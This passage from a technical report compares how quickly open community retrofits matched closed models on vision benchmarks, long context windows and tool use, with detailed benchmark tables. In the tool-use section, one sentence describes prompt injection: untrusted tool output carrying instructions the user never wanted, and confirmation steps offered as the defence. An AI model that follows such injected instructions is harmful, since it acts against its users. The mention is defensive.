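The MMMU lag depends heavily on which questions are counted. On the 10,500-question test set, InternVL2 scored 55.1 and GPT-4V 55.7, a gap only slightly larger than the standard error of either score, about half a point. If we take the gap at face value, InternVL2 had not caught up, and the next candidate in Chen and colleagues' results is InternVL 2.5, from December 2024. The lag then grows from 9.2 months to between 14.2 and 15.2 months, depending on the exact date in December.

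Most of this discrepancy arises because the retrofits did much worse on the test set than on the validation set. InternVL2 lost 7.6 points and LLaVA-NeXT-34B lost 6.4, while GPT-4V lost 1.1. Yue and colleagues mark which results came from a model's own developers. Every such result with both scores fell by between 4.3 and 6.4 points from validation to test, for open and closed models alike. Among the models that Yue and colleagues ran themselves, the largest fall was 3.5 points. The most likely reason is that developers tune their models and prompts on the validation questions, which are meant for that purpose. Lags measured on the validation set will therefore tend to be too short when the retrofit's score comes from its developers and the native model's score comes from an outsider.

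Chen and colleagues also list GPT-4V at 63.1 on the validation set, instead of 56.8. OpenAI kept updating the model after September 2023, so the higher figure may belong to a later version. InternVL2 scores 0.4 points below that figure when it answers each question once. Taking the majority answer from several attempts raised its score to 65.3, and anyone with the weights can do this without further training.

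### GPT-4o on two versions of the same exam

OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024 and reported 69.1 on the MMMU validation set. In December, Chen and colleagues reported 70.1 for InternVL2.5-78B and called it the first open model to pass 70%. It is built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, so it too is a community retrofit. The lag was between 6.6 and 7.6 months.

InternVL2.5-78B's one-point lead over GPT-4o could easily be luck on a test of 900 questions. The lead also depended on the prompt. The model scored 70.1 when told to reason step by step, but 3.7 points less when it answered directly, which would have left it behind GPT-4o. Chen and colleagues tried both methods and reported the higher score. This is a reasonable way to measure what a model can do, and a developer thinking about misuse would want that number. But GPT-4o's score came from OpenAI, and the comparison is fair only if GPT-4o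 was tested the same way.

MMMU-Pro, a harder version of MMMU, offers up to ten answers per question instead of the usual four, and half of the overall score comes from questions shown inside the image. InternVL2.5-78B scored 48.6 and GPT-4o scored 51.9, so the gap that seemed to close in December 2024 was still open on this test.

GPT-4o's ability to read text in images was much easier to match. It scored 736 out of 1,000 on OCRBench, which tests this skill. Seven weeks after GPT-4o came out, the smallest InternVL2 scored 754 with under a billion parameters. Its backbone was a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model, small enough to run on a phone. People who wanted to extract text from photographed documents therefore had an open alternative to GPT-4o within two months, while those who wanted help with diagrams in engineering exams had to wait until December at the earliest.

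Chen and colleagues' InternVL 2.5 rivalled GPT-4o on a leaderboard that combines eight academic benchmarks, but they noted that these benchmarks cover only some of what the models do and that open models still needed to improve.

### A tie with GPT-5 that depends on one test

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. The same month, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) presented InternVL3.5, the next generation of Shanghai AI Laboratory's models. The largest model builds on Alibaba's Qwen3-235B. They reported that it scored 74.1 on "general" multimodal tasks, compared with 74.0 for GPT-5.

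That average covers 13 benchmarks, and InternVL3.5's lead depends on OCRBench, where it beat GPT-5 by ten points. Without OCRBench, the averages are 72.8 for InternVL3.5 and 73.4 for GPT-5. GPT-5 was clearly better at understanding long videos and resisting misleading images, while InternVL3.5 was better at multilingual questions. Wang and colleagues ran most of GPT-5's tests themselves, so the conditions were at least similar for the two models.

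GPT-5 led InternVL3.5 on reasoning benchmarks, averaging 74.3 to 67.1. On MMMU, one of those benchmarks, GPT-5 scored 84.2 and InternVL3.5 77.7, a gap of 6.5 points. Another table in the same paper lists GPT-5 at 81.8, which would narrow the gap to 4.1. InternVL3.5 rose to 78.7, still below both GPT-5 scores, when it wrote several answers and another model picked the best one.

In August 2025, the lag was zero by the headline average, but a gap had just opened on MMMU. MMMU is the better choice for tracking GPT-5 because it continues the series that began with GPT-4V. An average over many tests can also stay level while the mix of tests changes.

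Wang and colleagues call part of InternVL3.5's training "native" because they trained all the parameters together on text and images. Under this report's definitions, InternVL3.5 is still a community retrofit, because Alibaba had already released the language model it was built on.

Z.AI's GLM-4.5V slightly beat InternVL3.5 on the reasoning average that summer (68.4 to 67.1), but it was Z.AI's retrofit of its own GLM-4.5-Air. Step-3, from the Chinese company StepFun, scored 64.7 and counts as an open native model because it accepted images from its release. A comparison of open and closed models on reasoning would therefore have used GLM-4.5V, while measuring the retrofit lag would have required InternVL3.5.

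Wang and colleagues also added vision to gpt-oss-20b, one of the two text-only models that OpenAI published in August 2025. By the end of that month, the modified model could answer questions about images and scored 72.6 on the MMMU validation set, above the 69.1 that OpenAI had reported for GPT-4o fifteen months earlier. The vision encoder came from a laboratory in Shanghai and added only 0.3 billion parameters to the language model's 20.9 billion.

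### The dated record

| Benchmark and score to match | Native model and release | First retrofit to match it | Lag in months | Source of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench English, 75.8 | GPT-4V, 25 September 2023 | LLaVA-NeXT-34B (79.3), 30 January 2024 | 4.2 | LLaVA |
| MMMU validation, 56.8 | GPT-4V, 25 September 2023 | InternVL2-Llama3-76B (62.7), 2 July 2024 | 9.2 | Yue and colleagues; Chen and colleagues |
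| MM-Vet v2, 66.3 | GPT-4V, 25 September 2023 | InternVL2-Llama3-76B (68.4), 2 July 2024 | 9.2 | Yu and colleagues |
| MMMU test, 55.7 | GPT-4V, 25 September 2023 | InternVL2.5-78B (61.8), December 2024 | 14.2 to 15.2 | Yue and colleagues; Chen and colleagues |
| MMMU validation, 69.1 | GPT-4o, 13 May 2024 | InternVL2.5-78B (70.1), December 2024 | 6.6 to 7.6 | Chen and colleagues |
| MMMU-Pro, 51.9 | GPT-4o, 13 May 2024 | None by December 2024 (best: 48.6) | More than 6.6 | Chen and colleagues |
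| MMMU validation, 84.2 | GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | None in August 2025 (InternVL3.5: 77.7) | Still open, under a month old | Wang and colleagues |

"First" here means first among the models in these sources. The time to match GPT-4V ranges from 4.2 months to about 15. Every row counts from the same day, so the difference comes entirely from the benchmark.

A developer planning a release should give most weight to the MM-Vet v2 row for general use, because it uses a single evaluator, and to the MMMU test row for exam-style reasoning. The MMBench row shows how early some vision skills arrive. Its questions about images are fairly basic, but a malicious user may not need more than the skills they test.

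### Late 2026

More recent tests mostly compare open models with closed ones and don't separate out the retrofits. In September 2026 Epoch AI, which put open models about seven months behind closed ones on its furniture-assembly test, reported that scores on the test had risen from 28% to 80% in ten months. If the rise was steady, at about five points a month, an open model seven months behind would trail by roughly 36 points, and would score little more than half as much as a closed model at 80%. The seven-month estimate is imprecise because the test has only 60 photographs. If each photograph counts once, a score near 80% has a standard error of about five points, or about a month of progress.

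In the same month, Bhat, Nayyar and colleagues (2026), in *VANTAGE-Bench*, tested 17 models on eight tasks. Most of them use footage from fixed cameras in places such as warehouses and roads. Five of the models were closed and twelve were open. The size of the gap, and even its direction, depended on the task:

| Task | Best open model | Best closed model | Open lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding every object of a given type | 87.0 (Cosmos3-Super) | 81.6 (Gemini 3.6 Flash) | +5.4 |
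| Finding the object that a phrase describes | 77.2 (Qwen3.5-9B) | 75.8 (Gemini 3.6 Flash) | +1.4 |
| Timing when an event starts and ends | 51.9 (Cosmos3-Super) | 55.7 (GPT-5.6 Sol) | −3.8 |
| Describing a video's events in order | 32.5 (Cosmos-Reason2-8B) | 37.3 (GPT-5.6 Sol) | −4.8 |
| Judging positions in an image | 75.6 (Qwen3-VL-32B) | 81.9 (GPT-5.6 Sol) | −6.3 |
| Answering questions about a video | 71.6 (Qwen3.5-9B) | 78.1 (GPT-5.6 Sol) | −6.5 |
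| Checking whether an event happened | 73.6 (Cosmos-Reason2-32B) | 82.0 (Gemini 3.6 Flash) | −8.4 |
| Tracking one object through a video | 64.7 (Cosmos3-Super) | 76.0 (Gemini 3.6 Flash) | −11.3 |
| Overall | 63.6 (Cosmos3-Super) | 69.5 (Gemini 3.6 Flash) | −5.9 |

Open models led at finding things in a single image and were furthest behind at tracking them over time. Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that the lead on phrases is small enough to be chance. The comparison again depends on the choice of closed model. Cosmos3-Super scored higher overall than Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.7), an older Google model, but Gemini 3.1 Pro was still better at tracking. All the scores come from one round of testing, so they show the gap in points. Converting it to months would require scores from a series of earlier closed models.

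Few, if any, of the open leaders on this list are vision retrofits like LLaVA and InternVL. Qwen3.5 is an open native model, since Alibaba released it with vision included. Qwen3-VL is a developer retrofit, Alibaba's own vision version of its Qwen3 language models. NVIDIA built at least some of its Cosmos models from weights that could already process images. Bhat and colleagues report that Qwen3-VL-8B, Cosmos-Reason2-8B and Cosmos3-Nano share a base, and that each has more training on physical scenes than the one before.

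That makes the Cosmos series a retrofit of a narrower skill. Across those three models, the tracking score rose from 33.1 to 59.2, while the score for timing events rose by less than four points. Outsiders can evidently add a great deal to a model that already has vision, so testing an open native model at release doesn't establish what it will later be able to do with video.

The tracking gain may be smaller outside this benchmark. NVIDIA researchers built VANTAGE-Bench with colleagues at Clemson University, and the tracking task uses synthetic warehouse footage from NVIDIA's own collection. NVIDIA has not published the exact mix of data it used to train the Cosmos models. If that mix contained similar footage, part of the 26-point rise comes from training on scenes like those in the test, and the models would track less well on a real street.

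## Long context: extended open models against Claude, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini

Community retrofits took about four months to match the length of text that Claude accepted in 2023, and their developers advertised a context window as long as GPT-4 Turbo's before OpenAI did. The retrofits took longer to use that much text reliably. The best community retrofit in an independent test from 2024 was advertised with a million-token window but was reliable only up to about 16,000 tokens. GPT-4 Turbo was reliable up to 64,000 in the same test.

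Language models read text in units called tokens, and 128,000 tokens is roughly 96,000 English words. A model's context window is the largest number of tokens it accepts at once. Meta's first LLaMA models, released in February 2023, had a window of 2,048 tokens, enough for a long newspaper article, and Llama 2 doubled it. In May 2023 Anthropic began offering Claude with a window of 100,000 tokens, enough for a novel.

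### Why a model fails past its training length

LLaMA and many later language models keep track of word order with rotary position embeddings (RoPE). To calculate how much one word should influence another, the model compares two lists of numbers, one for each word. RoPE takes the numbers in pairs and rotates each pair by an angle that grows with the word's position. The pairs turn at different speeds, like the hands of a clock. In the 7B version of LLaMA, each list has 64 pairs. The fastest turns 57 degrees per token, and the slowest takes about 54,000 tokens to make a full turn. Because RoPE rotates both lists, the words' positions affect the comparison only through the distance between them.

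Meta trained LLaMA on stretches of 2,048 tokens, over which the slowest-rotating component of its position encoding turns only 14 degrees. For two words 5,000 tokens apart, that component differs by 33 degrees, an angle that never came up in training. In *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation*, Chen, Wong and colleagues at Meta (2023) illustrated what can happen at such angles by fitting attention-score curves to random points within the first 2,048 tokens. The scores stayed roughly between −1 and 1 in that range, but beyond it the same curves could climb above 8,000.

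The problem also affects nearby words. If a question is at token 3,000 and the evidence is at token 2,900, a 2,048-token window should be enough, since they are only 100 tokens apart. Chen and colleagues found that the model still can't answer. The erratic attention scores of the most distant words probably outweigh those of the nearby evidence.

Training on longer text doesn't by itself extend a model's usable context much, or at least not quickly. After more than 10,000 training steps, the range over which LLaMA 7B could find a hidden number had grown from 2,048 tokens to 2,560.

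### Position interpolation

The Meta team's solution was to squeeze the new positions into the old range. If L is the old window and L' the new one, the model treats the token at position m as if it stood at

m × L / L'

When a window is extended from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens, L/L' is one quarter. Token 6,000 gets position 1,500, and the last token, number 8,191, gets 2,047.75, so no position exceeds the old limit. Neighbouring tokens are now a quarter of a position apart, which is also new to the model, but in-between positions are far less risky than positions outside the range. Chen and colleagues proved a limit on how far the attention scores can stray at in-between positions, about 600 times tighter than the known limit for positions outside the range.

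The rescaled model still needs some training. On a collection of books, the original LLaMA 7B had a perplexity of 7.2 with 2,048 tokens of text and over 1,000 with any more. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next word, so lower is better. Rescaling to 8,192 tokens brought it down to 16.1 without any training, and 200 steps of training brought it to 7.1. After 1,000 steps it was 6.95, better than the original because the model could draw on more of each book. Training mattered more for a window of 16,384 tokens, where perplexity fell from 112 to 6.8 after 1,000 steps.

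Crowding the positions hurts performance, and the loss grows with the window. On BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions about a short passage, LLaMA 7B's score fell from 76.1 to 73.2 when the team extended its window to 8,192 tokens, and to 64.7 at 32,768. They suspect that BoolQ requires close attention to word order.

### What YaRN changes

Position interpolation slows every rotation in a model's rotary position embedding by the same factor. With a 32-fold extension, the fastest rotation drops from 57 degrees per token to less than 2, so the positions of adjacent tokens become hard to tell apart. *YaRN* (Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues, 2023) reports that earlier extensions of this kind reached about eight times the original context window before the model's output deteriorated.

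YaRN slows each hand only as much as necessary. With the settings that Peng and colleagues recommend, this works out as follows for Llama 2, whose original window is 4,096 tokens:

- Hands that complete a turn in under 128 tokens keep their speed. They went round many times during training and mark the order of nearby words.
- Hands that need more than 4,096 tokens for a turn slow down by the full factor, as in position interpolation.
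- Hands in between slow down by an intermediate amount.

YaRN also multiplies the attention scores by a factor that grows with the length of the context extension, reaching about 1.8 at 32-fold, which makes the model concentrate more on the highest-scoring tokens.

This method made long context windows cheap to add. Llama 2 7B needed 400 training steps to reach 64,000 tokens and 200 more to reach 128,000. Training took 384 hours on an A100 graphics processor, or under $800 at $2 an hour. The model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell only from 43.8 to 41.7.

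Hobbyists supplied several of the ideas. The blogger kaiokendev found position interpolation at about the same time as Meta and used it to extend LLaMA's context to 8,000 tokens. The Reddit user bloc97, who later worked on YaRN, proposed slowing the rotations in the position encoding by different amounts.

### Why long-text training is still needed

The 64,000-token YaRN model had a perplexity of 2.42 at that length, but more than 10 on text twice as long. A further 200 training steps with a larger rescaling factor reduced the perplexity on the longer text to 2.37. Since the training text never exceeded 64,000 tokens, Peng and colleagues concluded that YaRN can extrapolate beyond its training lengths.

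That holds for perplexity but not for finding specific information in a text. In *RULER* (2024), Hsieh, Sun and colleagues at NVIDIA hid a number in filler text and asked the extended Llama 2 for it. The model found the number 99.2% of the time in 64,000 tokens and 39.6% of the time in 128,000. A model can largely predict the next word from the last few sentences, so it can have good perplexity on a long text without using much of what came earlier.

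Hsieh and colleagues also compared several versions of LWM, a 7B model that a Berkeley team built on Llama 2 and trained on texts of up to a million tokens. A version's scores dropped abruptly on inputs longer than its training texts. But on inputs of 256,000 tokens, the million-token version did worse than the 512,000-token version. Hsieh and colleagues think the million-token version was trained too little after its developers changed the rotation frequencies in its position encoding.

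*PoSE* (2023) describes a way to train a model for long context on short texts. The method skips over position numbers, so that a short text covers the positions of a long one. The model learns the rotation angles for the new positions but gets no practice at finding one fact in a book-length text.

### Retrofits matched the advertised windows almost at once

| Advertised window | First native model | First community retrofit | Lag in months |
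|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 tokens | Claude, May 2023 | YaRN on Llama 2 7B, September 2023 | About 4 |
| 128,000 tokens | GPT-4 Turbo, 6 November 2023 | YaRN on Llama 2 7B, September 2023 | −1 to −2 |
| 1,000,000 tokens | Gemini 1.5 Pro, February 2024 | LWM on Llama 2 7B, February 2024 | Under 1 |

Google initially opened Gemini's million-token window only to selected developers and business customers. If the lag in the last row were measured from general access, it would be negative too.

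Most of the four months in the first row were spent waiting for a base model. Meta published Llama 2 on 18 July 2023, and the 128,000-token version followed within eleven weeks. Meta was slightly faster with Code Llama, its developer retrofit of Llama 2 for programming, which reached about 100,000 tokens in August 2023. Meta's extension of LLaMA to 32,768 tokens in June was also a developer retrofit.

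In 2024 the company Gradient extended the context window of Llama 3 70B to a million tokens. Meta released Llama 3 on 18 April that year, so Gradient's model came after LWM.

These lags show how soon someone tried to extend a model's context window, because a builder can set any window in a configuration file and the model will accept text of that length whether or not it can use it. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Long Context* (2025) also distinguishes accepting long inputs from handling them well, and notes that earlier long-context models failed even simple retrieval tests.

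### How much of the window retrofits could use

RULER, the benchmark on which YaRN lost the hidden number, contains 13 tasks of four kinds, all of them generated by software:

- **Retrieval (8 tasks).** The model finds one or more hidden numbers or codes, sometimes among many similar decoys.
- **Tracking (1 task).** The text assigns a value to a variable, then that variable to another, and so on. The model lists every variable that ends up with the value.
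- **Aggregation (2 tasks).** The model names the most common words in a long list.
- **Question answering (2 tasks).** The model answers a question from one or two relevant paragraphs mixed in with irrelevant ones.

Hsieh and colleagues gave each model 500 examples of each task at six lengths, from 4K to 128K tokens. They defined a model's effective length as the longest one at which its average score still beat that of the original Llama 2 7B at 4K tokens. The score to beat was 85.6 for models tuned to follow instructions and 79.4 for base models.

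| Model | Kind | Claimed window | Effective length | Share of claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Closed native | 1M | Over 128K | Over 12% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Closed native | 128K | 64K | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Open native | 128K | 64K | 50% |
| GLM-4 9B | Open native | 1M | 64K | 6% |
| Gradient's Llama 3 70B | Community retrofit | 1M | 16K | 1.6% |
| LongLoRA, Llama 2 7B (base) | Community retrofit | 100K | 8K | 8% |
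| Together AI's Llama 2 7B | Community retrofit | 32K | 4K | 12% |
| YaRN, Llama 2 7B (base) | Community retrofit | 128K | Under 4K | Under 3% |
| LWM 7B | Community retrofit | 1M | Under 4K | Under 0.4% |

Two other extensions of Llama 2, LongChat 7B and LongAlpaca 13B, claimed 32K and also fell below the bar at 4K.

The native models also overstated their windows. The share of its window that a model uses can mislead, because what matters to someone with a long document is the effective length. GLM-4 used only 6% of its claimed million tokens, but that was as much text as GPT-4 Turbo used.

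Gradient's model scored 85.4 at 32K, 0.2 points below the threshold of 85.6. That average covers 6,500 answers, which gives a standard error of about 0.4 points, so the model's effective length could as easily have been measured as 32K. At 64K it scored 80.9, clearly below the threshold.

"Under 4K" means that a model was already below the bar on the shortest texts, where YaRN scored 77.3 and LWM 82.3. LWM then declined slowly, to 65.0 at 128K, a loss of 17 points against 15 for GPT-4 Turbo. Its main problem was that it was weak at every length. *100-LongBench* makes the general criticism that most long-context benchmarks don't separate long-context skill from a model's baseline ability. Size also matters, since of three Yi models trained in the same way, the 34B version held up much better than the 6B one. Most of the retrofits in the table have 7 billion parameters, so Gradient's 70B model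 is the best indication of what the method can do.

None of this showed up in the simplest tests. On the hidden-number task, Gradient's model scored perfectly up to 64K and 93.6 at 128K, and LWM scored perfectly at every length tested. Developers' own tests could be even more lenient. Chen and colleagues counted a distance as within reach if the model found the number in 20% of attempts.

### The best retrofit could find facts but not count

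The overall RULER scores conceal a split. Here are the scores at 128K tokens by kind of task:

| Model | Retrieval | Tracking | Aggregation | Question answering | All 13 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 99.6 | 100.0 | 90.9 | 74.1 | 94.4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 84.8 | 99.6 | 79.7 | 59.0 | 81.2 |
| GLM-4 9B | 94.4 | 97.7 | 49.7 | 63.6 | 83.1 |
| Gradient's Llama 3 70B | 84.9 | 56.2 | 41.4 | 59.8 | 72.1 |
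| Llama 3.1 70B | 78.9 | 59.2 | 39.8 | 47.6 | 66.6 |

Gradient's retrofit tied with GPT-4 Turbo at retrieval and question answering. It was far behind at tracking, where the model has to follow a chain of links, and at aggregation, where it has to take in the whole text. The retrofit would have been about as good for finding one paragraph in about three hundred pages of manuals, but worse for working out what a large program does, which requires following values from file to file.

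Each lag below runs from GPT-4 Turbo's release on 6 November 2023, except in the last row, where it runs from Gemini 1.5 Pro's release on 15 February 2024. The tests include Llama 3.1, which came out on 23 July 2024, so they can't have finished before then, and any gaps still open in them lasted at least until that date.

| Score to match on RULER | Native model | First retrofit to match it | Lag in months |
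|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval at 128K, 84.8 | GPT-4 Turbo | Gradient's Llama 3 70B, after 18 April 2024 | At least 5.4 |
| Question answering at 128K, 59.0 | GPT-4 Turbo | Gradient's Llama 3 70B, after 18 April 2024 | At least 5.4 |
| Effective length of 16K | GPT-4 Turbo | Gradient's Llama 3 70B, after 18 April 2024 | At least 5.4 |
| Effective length of 32K | GPT-4 Turbo | None (Gradient's missed by 0.2 points) | More than 8.5 |
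| Effective length of 64K | GPT-4 Turbo | None | More than 8.5 |
| Tracking at 128K, 99.6 | GPT-4 Turbo | None (best: 66.1, from the base version of LWM 7B) | More than 8.5 |
| Aggregation at 128K, 79.7 | GPT-4 Turbo | None (best: 41.4) | More than 8.5 |
| Effective length of 128K | Gemini 1.5 Pro | None | More than 5.2 |

The real lags may be longer or shorter than these. Hsieh and colleagues did not test Claude, whose 100,000-token version came out six months before GPT-4 Turbo. If Claude would have passed at 16K, the lag there grows to about eleven months. Although they work for NVIDIA, they also left out ChatQA 2, the company's 2024 extension of Llama 3. A strong result from that model might have closed one of the rows still open.

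RULER's tasks are artificial, and Hsieh and colleagues recommend it as a quick check on a model's behaviour, not as a substitute for realistic tests. It is very useful for dating when open models matched closed ones, because one team ran every model in the same way.

### Open native models take over

Open native models overtook the retrofits before Gradient started. Yi-34B, from 01.AI, had a claimed context of 200K tokens and an effective length of 32K. The Yi paper dates from March 2024, a month before Llama 3 came out. GLM-4 9B, which Zhipu (now Z.AI) released in June 2024, reached an effective length of 64K about seven months after GPT-4 Turbo did. Llama 3.1 70B reached 64K in July. The open-closed gap at 64K was therefore about seven months, while the retrofit lag was at least 8.5 months and still growing.

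Gradient's model still beat Llama 3.1 70B at 128K, by 72.1 to 66.6, although Meta had trained Llama 3.1 for that length. Llama 3.1 was ahead between 8K and 64K.

Developers built the retrofitters' methods into their own models. Code Llama slows the rotations in its position encoding by different amounts, as bloc97 had proposed, and Alibaba's first Qwen 7B used a related method from another Reddit post. Alibaba later trained Qwen2 on 32K tokens and extended its window to 128K at inference, but Qwen2 72B had an effective length of 32K. By mid-2024, outsiders who downloaded a new open model often got a long window with it and had much less reason to extend one.

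### Harder tests, and windows since 2024

Realistic tests make it harder to isolate the effect of the context window. *LongBench v2* (Bai, Tu et al., 2024) has 503 four-option multiple-choice questions on texts of 8,000 to 2 million words. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 57.7%, four points above the human baseline. The standard error on 503 questions is about 2.2 points, so the lead over humans is suggestive at best. Bai and colleagues credit o1-preview's result to its longer reasoning, which rescaling a model's position encodings would not provide.

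Many LongBench v2 texts don't fit in a 128K window. The median question about a body of code comes with 167,000 words, according to *Gated Differentiable Working Memory for Long-Context Language Modeling* (2026), or about 223K tokens if 96,000 words take up 128K tokens. Evaluators shorten texts that exceed a model's limit, so a model can be scored on these questions after seeing only part of the code.

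Fiction.live, a story-sharing website, runs a test that is closer to ordinary reading. Epoch AI describes it as 36 questions about 30 stories, which require tracking the order of events, understanding what characters know and inferring what the text only implies. The organisers cut each story to several lengths while keeping the key details, so the same questions can measure how a model's performance changes as the text grows.

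OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, was the first model to score 100% on this test at 128K tokens, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 achieves near-perfect performance on long context benchmark*. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 90.6%, which is about three questions behind, since each question is worth almost three points. Gemini led on longer texts, where The Decoder reported that o3's accuracy fell while Gemini's stayed more stable.

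No community retrofit is known to have been tested on Fiction.live or LongBench v2. A gap counts as open only when retrofits have been tested and fallen short, so the scores on these two benchmarks can't be recorded as open gaps.

Closed models' advertised context windows have grown little since Gemini 1.5 Pro. In July 2026, Dilmegani's *VELC-Bench* tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a million tokens each, the figure Google had announced more than two years earlier, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 on 200,000. The models' advertised windows may be longer than the lengths tested. The largest window advertised in this period was 10 million tokens, which Meta claimed in April 2025 for Llama 4 Scout, an open native model.

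## Tool use: fine-tuned open models against native function calling

OpenAI introduced function calling, its name for built-in tool use, on 13 June 2023. Thirteen months later Groq, a company that makes chips for running language models, published a community retrofit of Llama 3 that, by Groq's account, ranked first on the best-known public test of the skill. That test could score a model on a single reply. By August 2025 a small retrofit had also outscored GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 on a test with tasks that run over several exchanges. But GPT-5 scores below the older GPT-4o on the same test, so it's unclear what a high score means.

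### The function-calling loop

A language model only writes text, so it can't look up the weather or send an email. With function calling, it asks ordinary software to do these things. OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) uses the question of what the weather is like in Boston. The exchange goes roughly like this:

1. The developer's program sends the model the question and a description of each function it may use. Here there is one, `get_current_weather`, which takes a location (any text) and a unit (celsius or fahrenheit).
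2. The model decides whether it needs the function. If it does, it writes a call in JSON, a standard notation for structured data: `{"name": "get_current_weather", "arguments": {"location": "Boston", "unit": "fahrenheit"}}`.
3. The program reads the call, runs the function and gets a result, say 58 degrees and rain.
4. The program adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back. The model either answers the user or writes another call, and the loop repeats.

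The developer's code, not the model, executes the function and passes the result back, as Willison (2023) explained on the day of the release.

Developers could already ask a model in plain English to write function calls, but the format was unreliable. OpenAI fine-tuned new versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 to recognise when a call was needed and to write it correctly, which makes them native models for tool use. Developers could use them on the day of the announcement, so function calling has one start date, unlike GPT-4's vision, which has three.

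OpenAI also warned that text returned by an untrusted tool can contain instructions for the model to do things the user never wanted. It advised developers to ask users for confirmation before sending an email or making a payment. People who add tool use to open weights face the same problem, and nobody can make them add the confirmation step.

### Training a released model on calls that work

Fine-tuning an open model for tool use takes many thousands of examples, each with some function descriptions, a request and the correct call. Writing them by hand would take too long, so builders use language models to generate them. The generated examples are often wrong, but builders can test a function call by running it, which they can't do with an ordinary chat reply.

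Liu, Hoang and colleagues (2024), in *APIGen*, describe how a Salesforce team did this. They gathered 3,673 working functions, most of them public web services, and had open language models write requests and matching calls. Take a request for today's weather in both Palo Alto and Paris, with a function `get_weather` available. The right answer is two calls, `get_weather("Palo Alto", "today")` and `get_weather("Paris", "today")`. A faulty answer can fail at any of three checks:

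- The format check throws out anything that isn't valid JSON, and any call to a function that wasn't on the list, such as an invented `get_forecast`.
- The execution check runs the calls and throws out those that return an error, for example because an argument has the wrong type.
- The semantic check shows the request, the calls and the results to another language model. It catches an answer that ran perfectly but covered only Palo Alto.

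Liu and colleagues asked four open models for 40,000 examples each.

| Model that wrote the examples | Failed format | Failed execution | Failed on meaning | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 4,311 | 15,496 | 6,424 | 13,769 (34%) |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 3,311 | 12,341 | 7,963 | 15,385 (38%) |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 1,680 | 5,073 | 6,863 | 26,384 (66%) |
| DeepSeek-V2-Chat | 817 | 3,359 | 2,165 | 33,659 (84%) |

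Without the checks, nearly two thirds of the weakest writer's examples would have taught the model something wrong. The table also shows that builders no longer needed a closed model to produce the data, so OpenAI or Anthropic couldn't have stopped the work by refusing service. The Salesforce team then published about 60,000 of the checked examples for anyone to train on.

Later builders applied the same general scheme to whole conversations. In *GenesisFunc* (2026), rules check the format of the calls and whether the assistant's replies agree with what the tools returned. GPT-4o then looks for errors of meaning and gives each dialogue a confidence score.

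Fine-tuning a model on function calls can damage its other abilities. *Pelican-VL 1.0* (2025) reports that a first round of fine-tuning made the model much better at function calls but left it unable to do much else. It reports no loss of general conversation after training that included multi-turn dialogues. Salesforce guarded against the same problem in its largest *xLAM* model (2024) by using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Groq recommended sending only tool requests to its retrofit of Llama 3 and general questions to the unmodified model. The damage matters more to a company that wants one product than to someone with downloaded weights, who can easily run both models.

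### The first claims to have beaten GPT-4

Three retrofits from 2023 came with impressive comparisons, none of which is good evidence that open models had caught up.

Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2023) released *Gorilla* in May, a few weeks before OpenAI introduced function calling. They fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA 7B to write the line of code that loads a suitable machine-learning model from one of three online collections. Without any documentation to consult, Gorilla got 59.1% of the Torch Hub calls right and GPT-4 got 38.7%. On TensorFlow Hub, the scores were 83.8% and 18.2%. But the team had trained Gorilla on other questions about these same collections, while GPT-4 had to remember the exact names of hundreds of models from its general training. The team also tested the March 2023 version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet trained to call functions, so Gorilla's lead can't count as a negative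 lag.

In *ToolLLM*, Qin, Liang and colleagues (2023) collected 16,464 real web APIs and had ChatGPT invent tasks for them. They then used ChatGPT's new function-calling feature to work out solutions, so the native model generated the training data for its open competitor. They trained Llama 2 7B on 126,486 solved tasks to produce ToolLLaMA, which completed 66.7% of test tasks, against 64.8% for ChatGPT and 71.1% for GPT-4 when all three used the same search method. ChatGPT graded the results and agreed with human graders 87.1% of the time on whether a task had succeeded.

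The ToolLLaMA paper dates from July 2023, which would make the lag behind ChatGPT less than two months. Its abstract names LLaMA as the backbone but its experiments use Llama 2, so some of the scores may come from a later revision. ToolLLaMA did not match GPT-4's score. When the *xLAM* team ran the same benchmark in 2024, ToolLLaMA trailed a newer GPT-4 by 7 to 11 points, depending on how unfamiliar the tools were.

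The third, NexusRaven, came from Nexusflow. Its second version appeared in 2023 under a title claiming that it surpassed GPT-4 at function calling without worked examples, as listed in the references of *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025). Tests by others don't support that as a general claim. In one set of results from *RoTBench* (2024), the second NexusRaven picked the right tool 53% of the time under normal conditions, compared with 87% for GPT-4. The two tied, at 47%, only when every kind of interference was present. Each score seems to rest on just 30 questions, but a 34-point gap is too large to be explained by the small sample. In *CallNavi, A Challenge and Empirical Study on LLM Function Calling and Routing* (2025), NexusRaven never scored above 0.254 out of 1.

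The choice of test may explain some of this. Salesforce's later paper *ActionStudio* (2025) reports that GPT-4 scored 0.743 on a test named after NexusRaven, below an unmodified Mistral 7B at 0.821. The calls GPT-4 made were mostly correct, but it left out many that it should have made. If Nexusflow relied on this test or a similar one, GPT-4 was easy to beat.

### The Berkeley leaderboard changes under the models

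The Gorilla team later built the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, call the de facto standard. For many questions, its software splits the model's call into the function name and arguments and compares each with the accepted answers without running the call, so differences in spacing don't matter. For others, it runs the call and checks the result. Some questions offer only irrelevant functions, and the right response is to make no call.

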